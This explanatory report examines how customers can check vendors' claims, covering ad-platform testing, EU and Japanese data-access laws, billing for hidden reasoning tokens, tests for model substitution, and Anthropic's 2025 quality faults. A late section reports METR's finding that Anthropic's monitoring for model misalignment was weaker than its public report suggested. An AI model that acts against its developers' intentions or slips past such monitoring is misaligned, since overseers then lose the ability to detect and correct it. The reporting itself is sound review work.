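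Braun and Schwartz ran into this in 2018 while testing job ads on Facebook and Instagram with the City of Detroit. All 14 ads targeted people aged 18 to 40 within 20 miles of City Hall. Women made up 52.2% of the people who saw the ads for a domestic violence officer and 47.4% of those who saw the ads for a patrol officer. With more than 96,000 people, this gap is small but far too large to be due to chance. The researchers could detect it only because Facebook reported results by gender, and the system may have sorted people much more strongly by traits that Facebook didn't report.

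Adding a holdout group for each ad doesn't solve this. The advertiser then knows how much each ad achieved among the people the system chose for it, but those people still differ from ad to ad.

Burtch and colleagues confirmed the pattern in 181,890 A/B tests on Meta, where 22% of the differences between audiences exceeded the threshold, compared with 0.16% in lift tests. They argue that Meta designed the tests this way on purpose. An advertiser choosing between two ads to run on Meta wants to know how each will perform with the audience Meta will find for it, and the test measures the combined effect of the ad and its audience.

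This answer is useful to an advertiser that will apply it only on Meta, but not to one that wants to put the winning message on a poster, as Detroit did. It also doesn't measure incremental sales, because Meta's A/B tests count only conversions credited to an ad. The florist's ad B may have won by reaching regular customers who would have ordered anyway.

Researchers have made the same mistake as advertisers, which Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues (2025) criticize in *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests*. According to the American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025), Braun and Schwartz are concerned that people present the results as if they came from balanced experiments, but they don't object to the tests themselves.

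An advertiser can reduce the problem by giving the system less to decide. Burtch and colleagues recommend setting it to reach as many people as possible instead of finding buyers. Both ads should have the same budget, bids, schedule and audience, with placements chosen by hand, and each person should see an ad about once. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), a study of how comments under a post affect readers, used several of these settings.

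Hardly any advertisers meet these conditions. Only three of the 181,890 tests met the strictest version, and a search of two more years found 17 others. Those 20 tests showed little or no imbalance, but the sample is small. Advertisers can check the balance of their own tests only by age and gender, and Burtch and colleagues warn that passing this check doesn't guarantee that the audiences match in other ways.

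The settings also turn off most of a campaign's automation. Choosing placements by hand, for instance, switches off the indicator that a Meta campaign is fully "Advantage+". An advertiser can therefore get a cleaner comparison of two ads, but in a kind of campaign it may never otherwise run.

### Evidence on Performance Max and Advantage+

All the sales results above predate today's automated campaigns. Lewis and Rao's experiments ran from 2007 to 2011, eBay's ran in 2012, and the most recent by Gordon and colleagues ran in early 2020. Burtch and colleagues ran their tests recently, but they report whether the audiences matched, not how much the ads sold, and they don't separate Advantage+ from other campaigns.

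Google and Meta sell these campaigns and also supply the performance claims for them. Google's guidance on judging Performance Max doesn't give an incremental return. Google says there that advertisers who raised their ads from the worst to the best rating on its quality scale typically got 6% more conversions at a similar cost. The footnote describes a comparison of groups of ads with different ratings in late 2024, but doesn't mention random assignment. Advertisers that improved their ads may have improved their websites at the same time, which could also have raised conversions.

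The guidance directs advertisers to Google's own A/B experiments. *Performance Planner gains one-click apply to live Google Ads campaigns* (Rijo, 2026) describes a similar test for AI Max, the option that matches search ads to searches beyond the advertiser's keywords. Google runs part of an existing campaign with AI Max on and the rest with it off. Campaigns with a shared budget or a shared bidding strategy can't take part. An advertiser can also have Google apply the change automatically if the results are favorable, in which case Google runs the test, counts the conversions and acts on the outcome. Both parts of the campaign show ads, so the test doesn't measure how many customers would have come without any.

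An advertiser could answer the question on its own by running the automated campaign in one set of regions, a manual campaign in a second, and no ads in a third. But comparing two campaigns takes even more data than measuring one. In the florist chain's test, the standard error of the return was 0.8. The difference between two such returns, each measured against its own comparison regions, has a standard error of about 1.1. To tell an automated campaign that returns 2.5 from a manual one that returns 2, the chain would have to make each test about 20 times larger, spending $1 million on each campaign.

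### What sales figures leave out

A regional test gives the florist chain one number for the whole campaign. A return of 2 could mean that every channel returned 2, or that Shopping ads returned 3 and Display ads returned nothing. The chain could test each channel separately if it could switch channels off, but Performance Max doesn't allow that.

The measured return also applies only to the weeks of the test. Suppose the chain repeats the test six months later and gets a return of 1.2 instead of 2. The difference of 0.8 is smaller than its standard error of 1.1, so the chain can't be sure that anything changed. Even if a longer series of tests did establish a decline, the sales figures wouldn't show why it happened.

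Some harms don't affect sales. The FBI's ads on a sanctioned steel company's website probably had no measurable effect on the bureau's recruitment, and a bank whose ads ran on such a site could pass every holdout test while breaking the law. Detroit wanted job applicants who represented its residents. A lift test could have shown that the city's ads brought in more applicants while the system was steering men toward one job and women toward another.

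## Laws that entitle customers to data

An experiment can show what a campaign achieved, but advertisers still have to ask the vendor exactly what they paid for. Since March 2024, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/1925 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), better known as the Digital Markets Act, has given advertisers in the EU a legal right to some of this information.

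The Act applies to "gatekeepers", very large companies that the European Commission, the EU's executive, designates for particular services. For advertising, these are Amazon, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet. The Commission decided against designating the ad services of Apple, Microsoft and TikTok, partly because they are small in the EU, according to its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), a review of the Act's first two years. Customers of those ad services therefore don't get these rights.

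### What an advertiser can ask for

Any advertiser, however small, that buys ads from a gatekeeper can request data under the Act, and so can an agency or auditor that the advertiser authorizes. The data is free, but the gatekeeper only has to provide it on request.

Article 5(9) covers money. Every day, for each ad, the gatekeeper must supply:

- the price and fees the advertiser paid, including deductions and surcharges
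- the amount the publisher (the owner of the site or app that showed the ad) received, if the publisher consents
- the metrics that the gatekeeper used to calculate these amounts

If the publisher refuses, the advertiser gets that publisher's daily average instead.

Article 6(8) requires the gatekeeper to give advertisers access to its measuring tools and to the data they need for "their own independent verification of the advertisements inventory". The data must include non-aggregated data, in a form that lets advertisers run their own tools on it.

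Article 6(10) is broader. It gives business customers continuous access to the data that they and the people engaging with their products generate on the gatekeeper's service. Personal data is included only if the people concerned opt in.

In the US remedies case, the plaintiffs had to show that search-term data would help competition, whereas an EU advertiser doesn't have to show that it would use the data.

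### What Google and Meta supply

Google's *EU Digital Markets Act (EU DMA) Compliance Report* (2025) describes daily files with a row for each event Google billed, such as a click or a view. Suppose the florist has a shop in Dublin and pays 75 cents for a click on a search ad. The row for that click gives an ID number, the 75-cent price, and the billing method, which is per click. The florist could already see what it paid, and the file doesn't show what set the price.

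The files are more useful for ads on other companies' sites, where Google may take a fee from both the buyer and the seller. Suppose the florist pays €10. Google keeps €1.50 as the buyer's fee, puts €8.50 into the auction, and then takes €1.70 from the seller, so the site receives €6.80. If Google handled both sides and the site consents, the florist can see that Google kept about a third of its money.

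However, the file may not tell the florist which site showed the ad. Google's *About price transparency reports* lists the report columns for Campaign Manager 360 and Display & Video 360, two of its tools for larger advertisers. None of the columns gives the search term, site or app, so an advertiser would have to match the event ID to another record to find out where the money went.

Google also seems to give less than the Act requires when publishers don't consent. The Act requires the daily average for "that publisher", but the Display & Video 360 file combines all the non-consenting publishers, so an advertiser can't tell whether one of them kept far less of its money than the others.

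The totals may not match the advertiser's bill either. If the invoice is €1,000 and the files add up to €960, the €40 difference could come from traffic outside Europe, a correction for bots, late-arriving events, or rounding. Google gives all of these as possible reasons, but the advertiser can't tell which one applies, or whether Google has made a mistake.

How much Article 5(9) entitles advertisers to see depends on the meaning of "metrics". In Google's files it means the unit of charging, such as a click or a thousand impressions. A broader reading would include whatever determined the amount, such as the next ad's score. The difference could matter in cases like the one in PPC Land's *Amazon charged advertisers their full bid 79% of the time, FTC says*, which describes a US government lawsuit accusing Amazon of deceiving advertisers about its pricing by using what the article calls an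 "invented bidder". A file like Google's would record such a price correctly without showing whether a real rival had set it.

Meta has added less, and argues in its compliance report (Meta, 2026) that Ads Manager, its ordinary reporting tool, already meets most of the requirements because it offers more than 350 data points. The one new report for advertisers shows what outside apps were paid for carrying Meta's ads, but it doesn't cover Facebook and Instagram, where Meta is both the seller and the publisher.

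Meta and Google also interpret "non-aggregated" differently. Google supplies some figures for each click, while Meta counts the totals for an individual ad as non-aggregated. Suppose the florist's website recorded 900 visits from an ad, and the vendor billed for 1,000 clicks. If the data had a row for each click, the florist could look for the 100 clicks with no recorded visit and might find that they all came within the same hour. The florist could learn only that the totals differ from a single row for the whole ad.

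Meta also cites its accreditation by the Media Rating Council, but Article 6(8) entitles advertisers to carry out their own verification, which the council's audit doesn't let them do.

### Complaints and enforcement

The European Commission concluded in April 2026 that the new tools were "a clear step beyond the pre-DMA baseline" but had uneven effects in practice. Businesses, including small ones, complained that the data was too coarse to compare vendors, that campaign figures were inflated, and that they couldn't get raw logs. They also said that what gatekeepers call non-aggregated data isn't detailed enough to base decisions on, which is consistent with how Meta interprets the term. The Commission judged it too early to say whether the law needed changing, and left open stronger enforcement.

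None of the European Commission's fines under the Digital Markets Act so far has concerned the Act's advertising articles. The Commission's *Commission publishes 2025 report on the Digital Markets Act implementation* (2026) mentions two decisions with fines, one over limits on steering customers to offers elsewhere and the other over consumers' choices. In July 2026, the Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) announced two more, for favoring Google's own services in search results and for restricting steering in its app store. Without a decision on the advertising articles, Google's and Meta's interpretations of them apply in practice.

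### Search data for rivals

The Act doesn't appear to have given European advertisers the search terms that Google stopped listing in 2020, or the cost of each placement. Google's summary of its changes for advertisers includes prices and fees, click-level performance figures and YouTube data, but no additional search terms. European advertisers' main advantage over those elsewhere is information about fees.

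Advertisers can reasonably argue that Article 6(10) entitles them to more. When David searches for roses and clicks the florist's ad, his search is arguably data that he generated by engaging with the florist's offer. If a rare search counts as personal data, he would have to opt in before Google could share it, but that wouldn't justify withholding searches that don't identify anyone. Google says the data it already supplies satisfies the article. In June 2024 it opened a form for customers who want more, and it decides whether each request is within the law's scope. Google marks business users' feedback on data access as confidential in the public version of its report, so outsiders can't tell what those users asked for.

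Rival search engines have a much clearer right under Article 6(11), which entitles them to anonymized data on searches and clicks, including those on ads, at a fair price. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Rolling with the Punches*, Google introduced a half-price tier in 2025 for companies with revenue below €50 million and let buyers try a 5% sample first. The European Commission has pushed for more. It opened proceedings in January 2026 to specify how Google must comply, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest DMA Developments*, and proposed measures in April in *Commission proposes measures to Google on sharing search engine data* (2026).

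A competing search engine may therefore be able to buy data on searches that the florist paid for and can't see. This makes sense if the aim is to help other search engines compete. It also weakens the claim that Google can't safely share more search data than advertisers already get, although the florist can sometimes match a search to an order and a competing search engine can't.

### Japan's reports to a ministry

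Japan's Act on Improving Transparency and Fairness of Digital Platforms took effect in 2021. The government extended it to digital advertising in 2022 and designated Google, Meta and Yahoo Japan, which is now part of LY Corporation.

These companies must publish their terms, including the main factors they use for ranking, and give business customers notice of changes. They must also say whether customers can obtain the data the platform holds about their business, and on what conditions, though a platform can comply by saying that it doesn't provide the data.

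Each company also sends the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry a yearly report that includes an assessment of its own conduct. The ministry asks customers and outside experts for their views and publishes its own evaluation. Advertisers now have an advice desk where they can take complaints about these platforms, and the ministry can then raise recurring problems with the company.

This suits problems that are hard to see from a single account, because a ministry that hears from 200 advertisers in the same week has good reason to question the vendor. But the ministry relies mostly on publicity and persuasion. A company that defies an order to disclose its terms faces a fine of at most 1 million yen (less than $10,000), whereas fines under the Digital Markets Act can reach 10% of worldwide revenue.

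### What the EU AI Act gives business users

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. It places duties on both the provider that develops the system and the "deployer", the business that uses it.

Under Article 13, the provider must supply instructions that cover, among other things:

- what the system is for, and how accurate it is
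- known circumstances in which it could cause harm
- how people should oversee it and interpret its output
- changes to the system that the provider planned in advance
- how the deployer can collect and read its logs, where relevant

Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. If it finds a serious risk, it must stop using the system and tell the provider and the authorities. It must also keep any automatic logs that it controls for at least six months, but when a system runs on the provider's servers, the logs may be there too.

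Most advertising falls outside these rules, including the florist's ads for bouquets. But the Act lists systems intended for placing targeted job ads as high-risk, so an employer using a specialized recruitment tool might have rights. It is less clear that a general ad system like Meta's would count, because much depends on the purpose the provider states.

These duties also do not apply yet. Most were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers have agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for the uses on the Act's list, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The delay is part of a package called the AI Omnibus, which negotiators were still discussing in late April, according to the Advertising Information Group's *AIG Newsletter 27 April 2026* (2026).

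### Instructions compared with verification

Facebook's video error shows why advertisers need data as well as explanations. Facebook told advertisers how it calculated average viewing time, but its software calculated it differently. A legal right to an explanation would have got them the same wrong description. With a record of each view, they could have calculated the average themselves and found the error.

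But data is hard to judge without a standard. Suppose an employer buys a system that screens job applications, and the provider states in the instructions that it wrongly rejects 5% of suitable applicants. The employer has people review 50 suitable applications and finds that the system rejected eight. At the stated rate, it should have rejected two or three, and the chance of eight or more is about 1 in 300. This is good evidence that the system is performing worse than promised, at least on this employer's applicants. If the provider had never stated an error rate, the employer would know only that the system had wrongly rejected eight of the 50.

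An EU advertiser may be able to use the data it gets to check that Google billed for the right number of clicks, but neither Article 5(9) nor Article 6(8) requires Google to say how accurately it predicts which clicks will lead to orders. Under the AI Act, by contrast, the employer will get a stated accuracy but no right to the provider's test results, so it has to check that figure against whatever records it holds.

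### Privacy, trade secrets and bulky data

Privacy is a serious objection to sharing individual searches or views, but a much weaker one to sharing fees or the cost of ads on each site. One compromise, which gatekeepers already offer in some form, is a secure environment where advertisers can analyze detailed records without exporting them. Advertisers can answer many questions this way, but the vendor still controls both the environment and the data, so they can find errors in the vendor's arithmetic but might miss errors in the underlying records.

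The Digital Markets Act mostly avoids vendors' objections about trade secrets and gaming because it requires disclosure of prices and results, not auction formulas, so an advertiser can't check whether Google applied its formula correctly. The European Commission can, because it can demand access to a gatekeeper's data and algorithms, but advertisers have no right to see what it finds.

The complaints that the data is too bulky and that it is too aggregated can both be right, because they concern different vendors and customers. An advertiser that pays for 2 million impressions a day would accumulate 120 million rows in the 60 days that Google keeps each file available, and a spreadsheet holds about a million. The florist's clicks would fit easily, but it probably has nobody to analyze them. It can authorize an agency to collect the files for free, but the agency would charge for the analysis.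 For a shop that spends €300 a month on ads, that fee could easily exceed any overcharge the agency found.

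## What AI companies show their customers

Suppose the florist also pays for an AI model that drafts replies to customers' emails. The florist's software sends each email to the vendor through an API (application programming interface), and the vendor's servers return a reply and add a charge to the bill. The florist can read the reply but can't inspect the model, because it runs on the vendor's computers.

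### Hidden reasoning on the bill

AI vendors usually charge by the token, a chunk of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. Many models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Vendors charge for this reasoning as well as the answer, but often show the customer only the answer.

Take a reply with 500 visible tokens and 4,500 hidden ones, at $10 per million tokens:

(500 + 4,500) × $10 / 1,000,000 = $0.05

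The florist pays 5 cents, of which 4.5 cents is for text it can't read. This ratio is realistic. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *CoIn* that the reasoning produced by models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek was often at least ten times as long as the answer.

Vendors disclose the charge itself. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) quotes OpenAI's documentation, which stated that reasoning tokens "are billed as output tokens" although customers can't see them. Google had a similar rule for its Gemini models. The API also returns the number of reasoning tokens, which was 2,624 in one example. So the florist can see how many reasoning tokens it is billed for, but it has to trust the vendor's count.

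Sun and colleagues give two reasons why vendors hide the reasoning text. It is long and sometimes speculative, so it can clutter a reply, and showing it would help rivals with distillation, which means training a cheaper model to imitate a better one. Distillation is a serious commercial worry and a reason to keep the text from customers and rivals, but it is no reason to prevent an independent auditor from counting the text.

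A vendor that is paid by the token has an incentive to report too many. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) analyzes this as a principal–agent problem and describes a way to overcharge customers even when they can see the text. The same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. For example, "roses" can be a single token or two tokens, "ro" and "ses". If the model produced one token and the vendor reports two, the customer sees the same word and pays double for it.

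Publishing more information makes this harder but doesn't prevent it. If the vendor discloses how likely the model was to choose each token, a customer could reject an implausible split. The researchers show that the vendor then can't expect to find the longest plausible split in a practical amount of computing time. But they also wrote a quick search that finds plausible splits at least as long as the true one, and the extra revenue exceeded the cost of running it. This shows that a vendor could profit from such a search, but it isn't evidence that any vendor has done so.

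Charging by the character would remove the vendor's temptation to overcount tokens in visible text, because "roses" has five letters however the vendor splits it. It wouldn't help with the other 4,500 tokens, because the florist can't see them to count their letters.

### A proposed check on the count

CoIn, short for "Counting the Invisible", is a proposal for letting an auditor check hidden tokens without reading most of them. It works like this:

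1. The vendor divides the reasoning into blocks of a few hundred tokens. It uses software chosen by the auditor to turn each token and each block into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents meaning.
2. It runs each token's numbers through a hash function, which produces a short code that changes if the input changes. It combines these codes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single code is left. The vendor gives this last code to the auditor, and from then on it can't alter a token without the code failing to match.
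3. A customer who suspects padding picks some blocks and a random tenth of the tokens in each. The vendor supplies the numbers for those tokens, and the auditor checks that they lead to the same final code.
4. Two small neural networks judge whether the tokens fit their block and whether the block fits the answer. This is meant to catch a vendor that adds filler to reach the number it billed.

If no block passes, the auditor flags the reply, and the customer can ask the vendor to justify the charge by showing the original reasoning.

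Sun and colleagues tested CoIn by adding fake tokens to reasoning from a DeepSeek model. When they added three fake tokens for every real one, the better version of CoIn caught an average of 94.7% of the padded replies. When fake tokens made up 10%, it caught 40.1%.

They argue that a vendor has little to gain from such light padding. That is true for one reply, since another 450 tokens would raise the florist's bill from 5 cents to 5.45 cents. But a vendor with $1 billion of similar sales would collect about $90 million more. Customers are also least likely to notice light padding, so it seems the more plausible danger.

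A single flag from CoIn proves little, but an audit of many replies makes an honest vendor easy to tell from a dishonest one. If CoIn flags 10% of honest replies and 40% of lightly padded ones (the 10% is a made-up figure for illustration), an audit of 100 replies should produce about 10 flags for an honest vendor and 40 for one that pads every reply lightly.

False alarms are a problem because genuine reasoning can include approaches that fail. A model may use a thousand tokens on one, and the customer owes for those too. The network that compares blocks with answers misjudged about 12% of the genuine blocks.

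The tests also used only padding made from random words, repeated text, and passages from other documents. A dishonest vendor could have a cheap model write new reasoning that fits the question, and that padding would probably score much better.

The main obstacle is that CoIn needs the vendor's cooperation. The vendor has to produce the embeddings and answer the auditor's requests, which reveals something about the reasoning. When Sun and colleagues tried to reconstruct hidden blocks from the exposed data, they recovered much of the meaning but little of the wording. A company worried about distillation may think that reveals too much.

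Without an audit, the florist can still compare vendors by the cost of a finished task. If one model drafts 1,000 acceptable replies for $50 and another does so for $30, the florist doesn't need to know how many tokens each one used. This comparison protects the florist from a vendor that is expensive overall, but it can't show whether the cheaper vendor counts tokens honestly. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) examines a further question, whether vendors that charge more for a setting that promises more reasoning actually deliver it.

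### Testing which model answered

The florist also has to trust that it is getting the model it pays for. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists the ways a provider might substitute another model. The provider might use a smaller model from the same family, an unrelated model, a version with further training, or a quantized version, which stores the model's numbers less precisely so that it costs less to run. A provider can make any of these substitutions by mistake or on purpose.

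One good answer doesn't show that an API is running the advertised model, because a cheap model often gives good answers too. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) proposed sending the same prompts repeatedly to the API and to a copy of the model known to be genuine, then testing statistically whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same model.

Suppose the auditor asks each of them 100 times to name a flower:

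| | Rose | Tulip |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine copy | 70 | 30 |
| API | 50 | 50 |

Two answers from the genuine copy match 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Two from the API match 50% of the time, and so do one from each. The test combines these numbers:

gap = 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08

If both were the same model, any gap would be due to chance. To estimate how large a gap chance alone can produce, the auditor can shuffle the 200 answers into two random piles, calculate the gap again, and repeat this thousands of times. A gap as large as the one in the table would appear in only about one in 170 shuffles, so the API is probably serving something else.

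Real answers are longer than one word, so the researchers used a simple measure of how closely two texts match, position by position. With about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across a range of altered models. They then tried it on 31 commercial endpoints (addresses where a company serves a model) that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of the models Meta had published. The differences don't prove dishonesty, because a faulty setup can also cause them, but customers weren't getting quite the model they were offered.

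*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* examines several of the method's weaknesses. Quantized models are hard to detect from the text of their answers alone, because those answers can be very close to the original model's. A provider could also recognize the test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. A stronger test is possible with the model's probabilities for each token, but many APIs don't supply them.

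A provider can also substitute the cheaper model only some of the time. If the API in the example used it for one request in ten, about 68% of its answers would be roses instead of 50%. The difference from the genuine copy would shrink from 20 percentage points to 2, and the auditor would need about 100 times as many answers to detect it.

Later studies have focused on resellers, which buy access to a vendor's model and sell it on. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same statistical test to three unofficial resellers, using mathematics, science and safety questions. The models one reseller sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 answered both the mathematics and the science questions differently from the official versions. The researchers warn that passing the test doesn't certify a reseller, because the test covers only the answers they sampled. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*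 (2026) presents a cheaper test, tried on 16 models, that also tries to identify which model actually answered and estimate its share of the requests.

All of these tests need a genuine copy of the model for comparison. A reseller's customer can use the developer's official API, and anyone with enough computing power can run a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) are public. But a customer that buys a closed model directly from its developer has nothing independent to compare it with.

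### Proof from the vendor

A vendor could instead prove which model it used. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) acknowledges that a user today "cannot check" that a reply came from the model the developer names, and presents a prototype called FlashProve. The vendor publishes a commitment, a file computed from the model's weights that the vendor can't later match to different weights. The vendor then sends each reply with a cryptographic proof that the committed model produced it. The customer can check the proof without learning the weights.

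Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives figures for Llama 4 Maverick, a large model whose weights Meta has published. Preparing the commitment, which covers roughly 16 million requests, takes about 39 minutes. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and the customer needs around 17 seconds to check it. Producing the proof takes about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving, and 94 times under the heaviest load tested.

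No vendor will prove every reply at that price, but proving a random sample would be enough. Suppose the florist can demand a proof for one reply in 1,000, chosen at random after the vendor has answered. The vendor's computing costs would rise by about 7%. Over 100,000 replies, the florist would demand 100 proofs. If the vendor had used a cheaper model for 5% of replies, the chance of missing every substitution would be 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%.

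The proof identifies a set of weights but doesn't show that they are any good. It is more useful if an outside evaluator has tested a model with the same commitment, because the florist then knows the evaluator's results apply to the model it is using. Anthropic also cautions that its paper, its formal mathematical proof and the code that runs may not match in every detail.

### When Claude got worse

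FlashProve would confirm that the right model had produced a reply, but it wouldn't show a customer when the model's answers were getting worse. In August 2025 users began to complain that Anthropic's model Claude was giving worse answers. In the post *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), one programmer complains of "dumber edits, lost context, contradictions" in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the problem looked at first like normal variation, as the price increases in Google's ad auction had.

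On September 17, 2025, Anthropic published *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, a detailed explanation of three faults that had occurred at the same time. The first sent some requests to servers set up for a different purpose. The second put odd characters into some replies, such as foreign letters in an English sentence. The third sometimes made the system pass over the most likely next token.

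The first fault began on August 5 and affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. On August 29 a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the fault much worse, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so one user could get several bad replies in a row while most others noticed nothing.

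This helps explain why customers disagreed about whether there was a problem. Suppose 5% of the florist's draft replies are normally unusable, and every misdirected request produces an unusable draft. If 0.8% of requests were misdirected, the florist would have to grade about 7,000 drafts from before the fault and 7,000 from after it to distinguish the change from chance. If 16% were misdirected, about 36 from each period would be enough.

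Anthropic had more data than any customer, but it was also slow. It opened an incident in early September, about four weeks after the first fault began. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public incident log, shows that it had identified the causes by September 12. Its full explanation came 43 days after the first fault began. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the company admitted the faults had gone unnoticed internally for too long. Anthropic's tests hadn't picked up what users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Its privacy rules also limited when engineers could read users' conversations, so they had trouble finding examples to study. Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

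The disclosure was more detailed than those of the advertising companies. It named the affected models, dated the faults and explained the causes. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduced the dates for two of the faults, August 5 to September 4 and August 26 to September 5. A business that kept its records could recheck its most important replies from those weeks, though it couldn't tell from the dates alone which replies were affected.

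Customers also suspected that Anthropic had made the model worse on purpose to save computing power. In its postmortem, the company said it never makes its models worse to cope with heavy use or busy hours. The technical faults it described fit what users saw, which makes the denial more believable. But customers can't check it, and a deliberate cut in quality could look the same to them as a fault.

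Customers can protect themselves a little by grading the model's replies to a fixed set of test emails every day. Some vendors let customers choose a dated version of a model, which helps with deliberate updates but not with faults like these, because the servers malfunctioned while the version stayed the same. The EU AI Act requires providers to describe only the changes they planned in advance.

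### What Anthropic's private report revealed

Anthropic had missed the 2025 faults, so outsiders might reasonably ask how well it watches for more dangerous problems. In August 2026 it published a report on the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means acting against their developers' intentions. The company judged the risk to be low as of July. It gave a fuller internal version of the report to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models.

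Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk was probably low, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. But they thought so mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do great harm, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that the company had left out of the public version.

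A careful reader of the public report could therefore have accepted the right conclusion and still trusted the monitoring too much. The reviewers' judgment is informal, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal report and didn't examine the monitoring systems. But the withheld examples made them less confident in the monitoring, as one would expect if a company prefers to publish its more reassuring evidence.

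Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. The company redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions. The veto still matters to anyone who reads several such reviews, because any that a company blocked would never appear.

METR got much better access for its next assessment, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, but it could publish less of what it found. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and tell readers which kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss.

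Anthropic's August report also covered research speed, and here too the public and private versions left different impressions. Brinsa (2026) compares their wording in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The public version put the speedup at "not yet" a factor of 2. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. The public wording was accurate, but few readers would have guessed from it that the estimate was so close to 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

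Reviews like these give the public a second opinion on dangers that no customer could assess. But the florist can't use them to check whether its bill is correct or whether last Tuesday's replies were worse than usual.

### Ads in ChatGPT

In 2026 OpenAI also began selling ads in ChatGPT. Advertisers in the early pilot paid a lot and got very little information about their results. EMARKETER's *OpenAI gives ChatGPT ads a performance marketing boost* gives the initial price as $60 per thousand impressions, with roughly $200,000 up front. Digiday described the reports at this stage as essentially impressions and clicks. If one impression in 200 led to a click, an advertiser could calculate that each click cost $12, but the reports didn't show whether anyone who clicked had bought anything.

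OpenAI added the basic tools within months. OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026), published on May 5, announced an Ads Manager where businesses could buy ads themselves, and an option to pay by the click. It also described two ways for advertisers to report sales to OpenAI, either through a pixel (a piece of code on their site) or through a direct connection from their servers. From June, some advertisers could let OpenAI's system aim for conversions, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT Ads gains view-through conversions with a fixed 1-day window*.

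The reports now cover impressions, clicks, spending, conversions and average prices, according to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *Measure Results* explains that advertisers can chart some of these figures and download them by day. The help pages also describe a second-price auction that takes account of each ad's relevance. Because OpenAI estimates the relevance itself, advertisers can't check the price of a click, which is also true on Google.

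OpenAI has been careful with view-through conversions, which are purchases made within a day of seeing an ad by people who didn't click it. It reports the figure but doesn't use it to steer campaigns. The figure can easily mislead because many of these buyers would have ordered anyway. A system that got credit for all of them could improve its score by showing ads to the florist's regular customers. PPC Land takes OpenAI's choice as a sign that the company won't stand behind the figure, but preventing this is a better reason for it.

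Advertisers disagree about whether the reports are now good enough. Sebastian Bonnet, an agency strategist quoted in AdNews' *Advertisers say ChatGPT Ads have closed the measurement gap*, said clients could now track impressions, clicks and conversions by brand and region, and make "a real performance case" for the ads. Zéa Hirsh, who buys ads at another agency, said visibility was still the biggest concern. In EMARKETER's *ChatGPT advertisers push for prompt-level reporting and stronger placement insights*, Hirsh explains that buyers "can't see exactly what users are asking" when their ads appear. Both can be right, because a report can show an ad's results without showing what users asked before they saw it.

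Suppose the florist's ad gets 40 clicks from people planning weddings and 40 from people whose houseplants are dying, and all its orders come from the first group. The florist sees 80 clicks and a low order rate. OpenAI has added a way to exclude some kinds of audience or topic, but the florist doesn't know to exclude houseplants. Google's search terms report, even after the 2020 cut, would probably have listed the more common of these searches.

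OpenAI's reason for withholding the prompts is privacy, which is a stronger reason here than it was for Google. People tell ChatGPT about their illnesses, marriages and debts, often at length, and a single conversation can identify someone even without a name. OpenAI promises to show advertisers only totals, never individual conversations. It could keep that promise and still report a broad topic, such as "wedding planning", once enough people had clicked the ad in conversations about it. The florist would have to rely on OpenAI to sort the conversations correctly, but it would at least learn about the houseplants.

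Buyers also want to know how many sales the ads cause. According to Digiday's *OpenAI opens up ChatGPT ads manager to the U.S*, OpenAI has promised measurement by outside companies. Without a holdout experiment, that would only give advertisers a second count of conversions.
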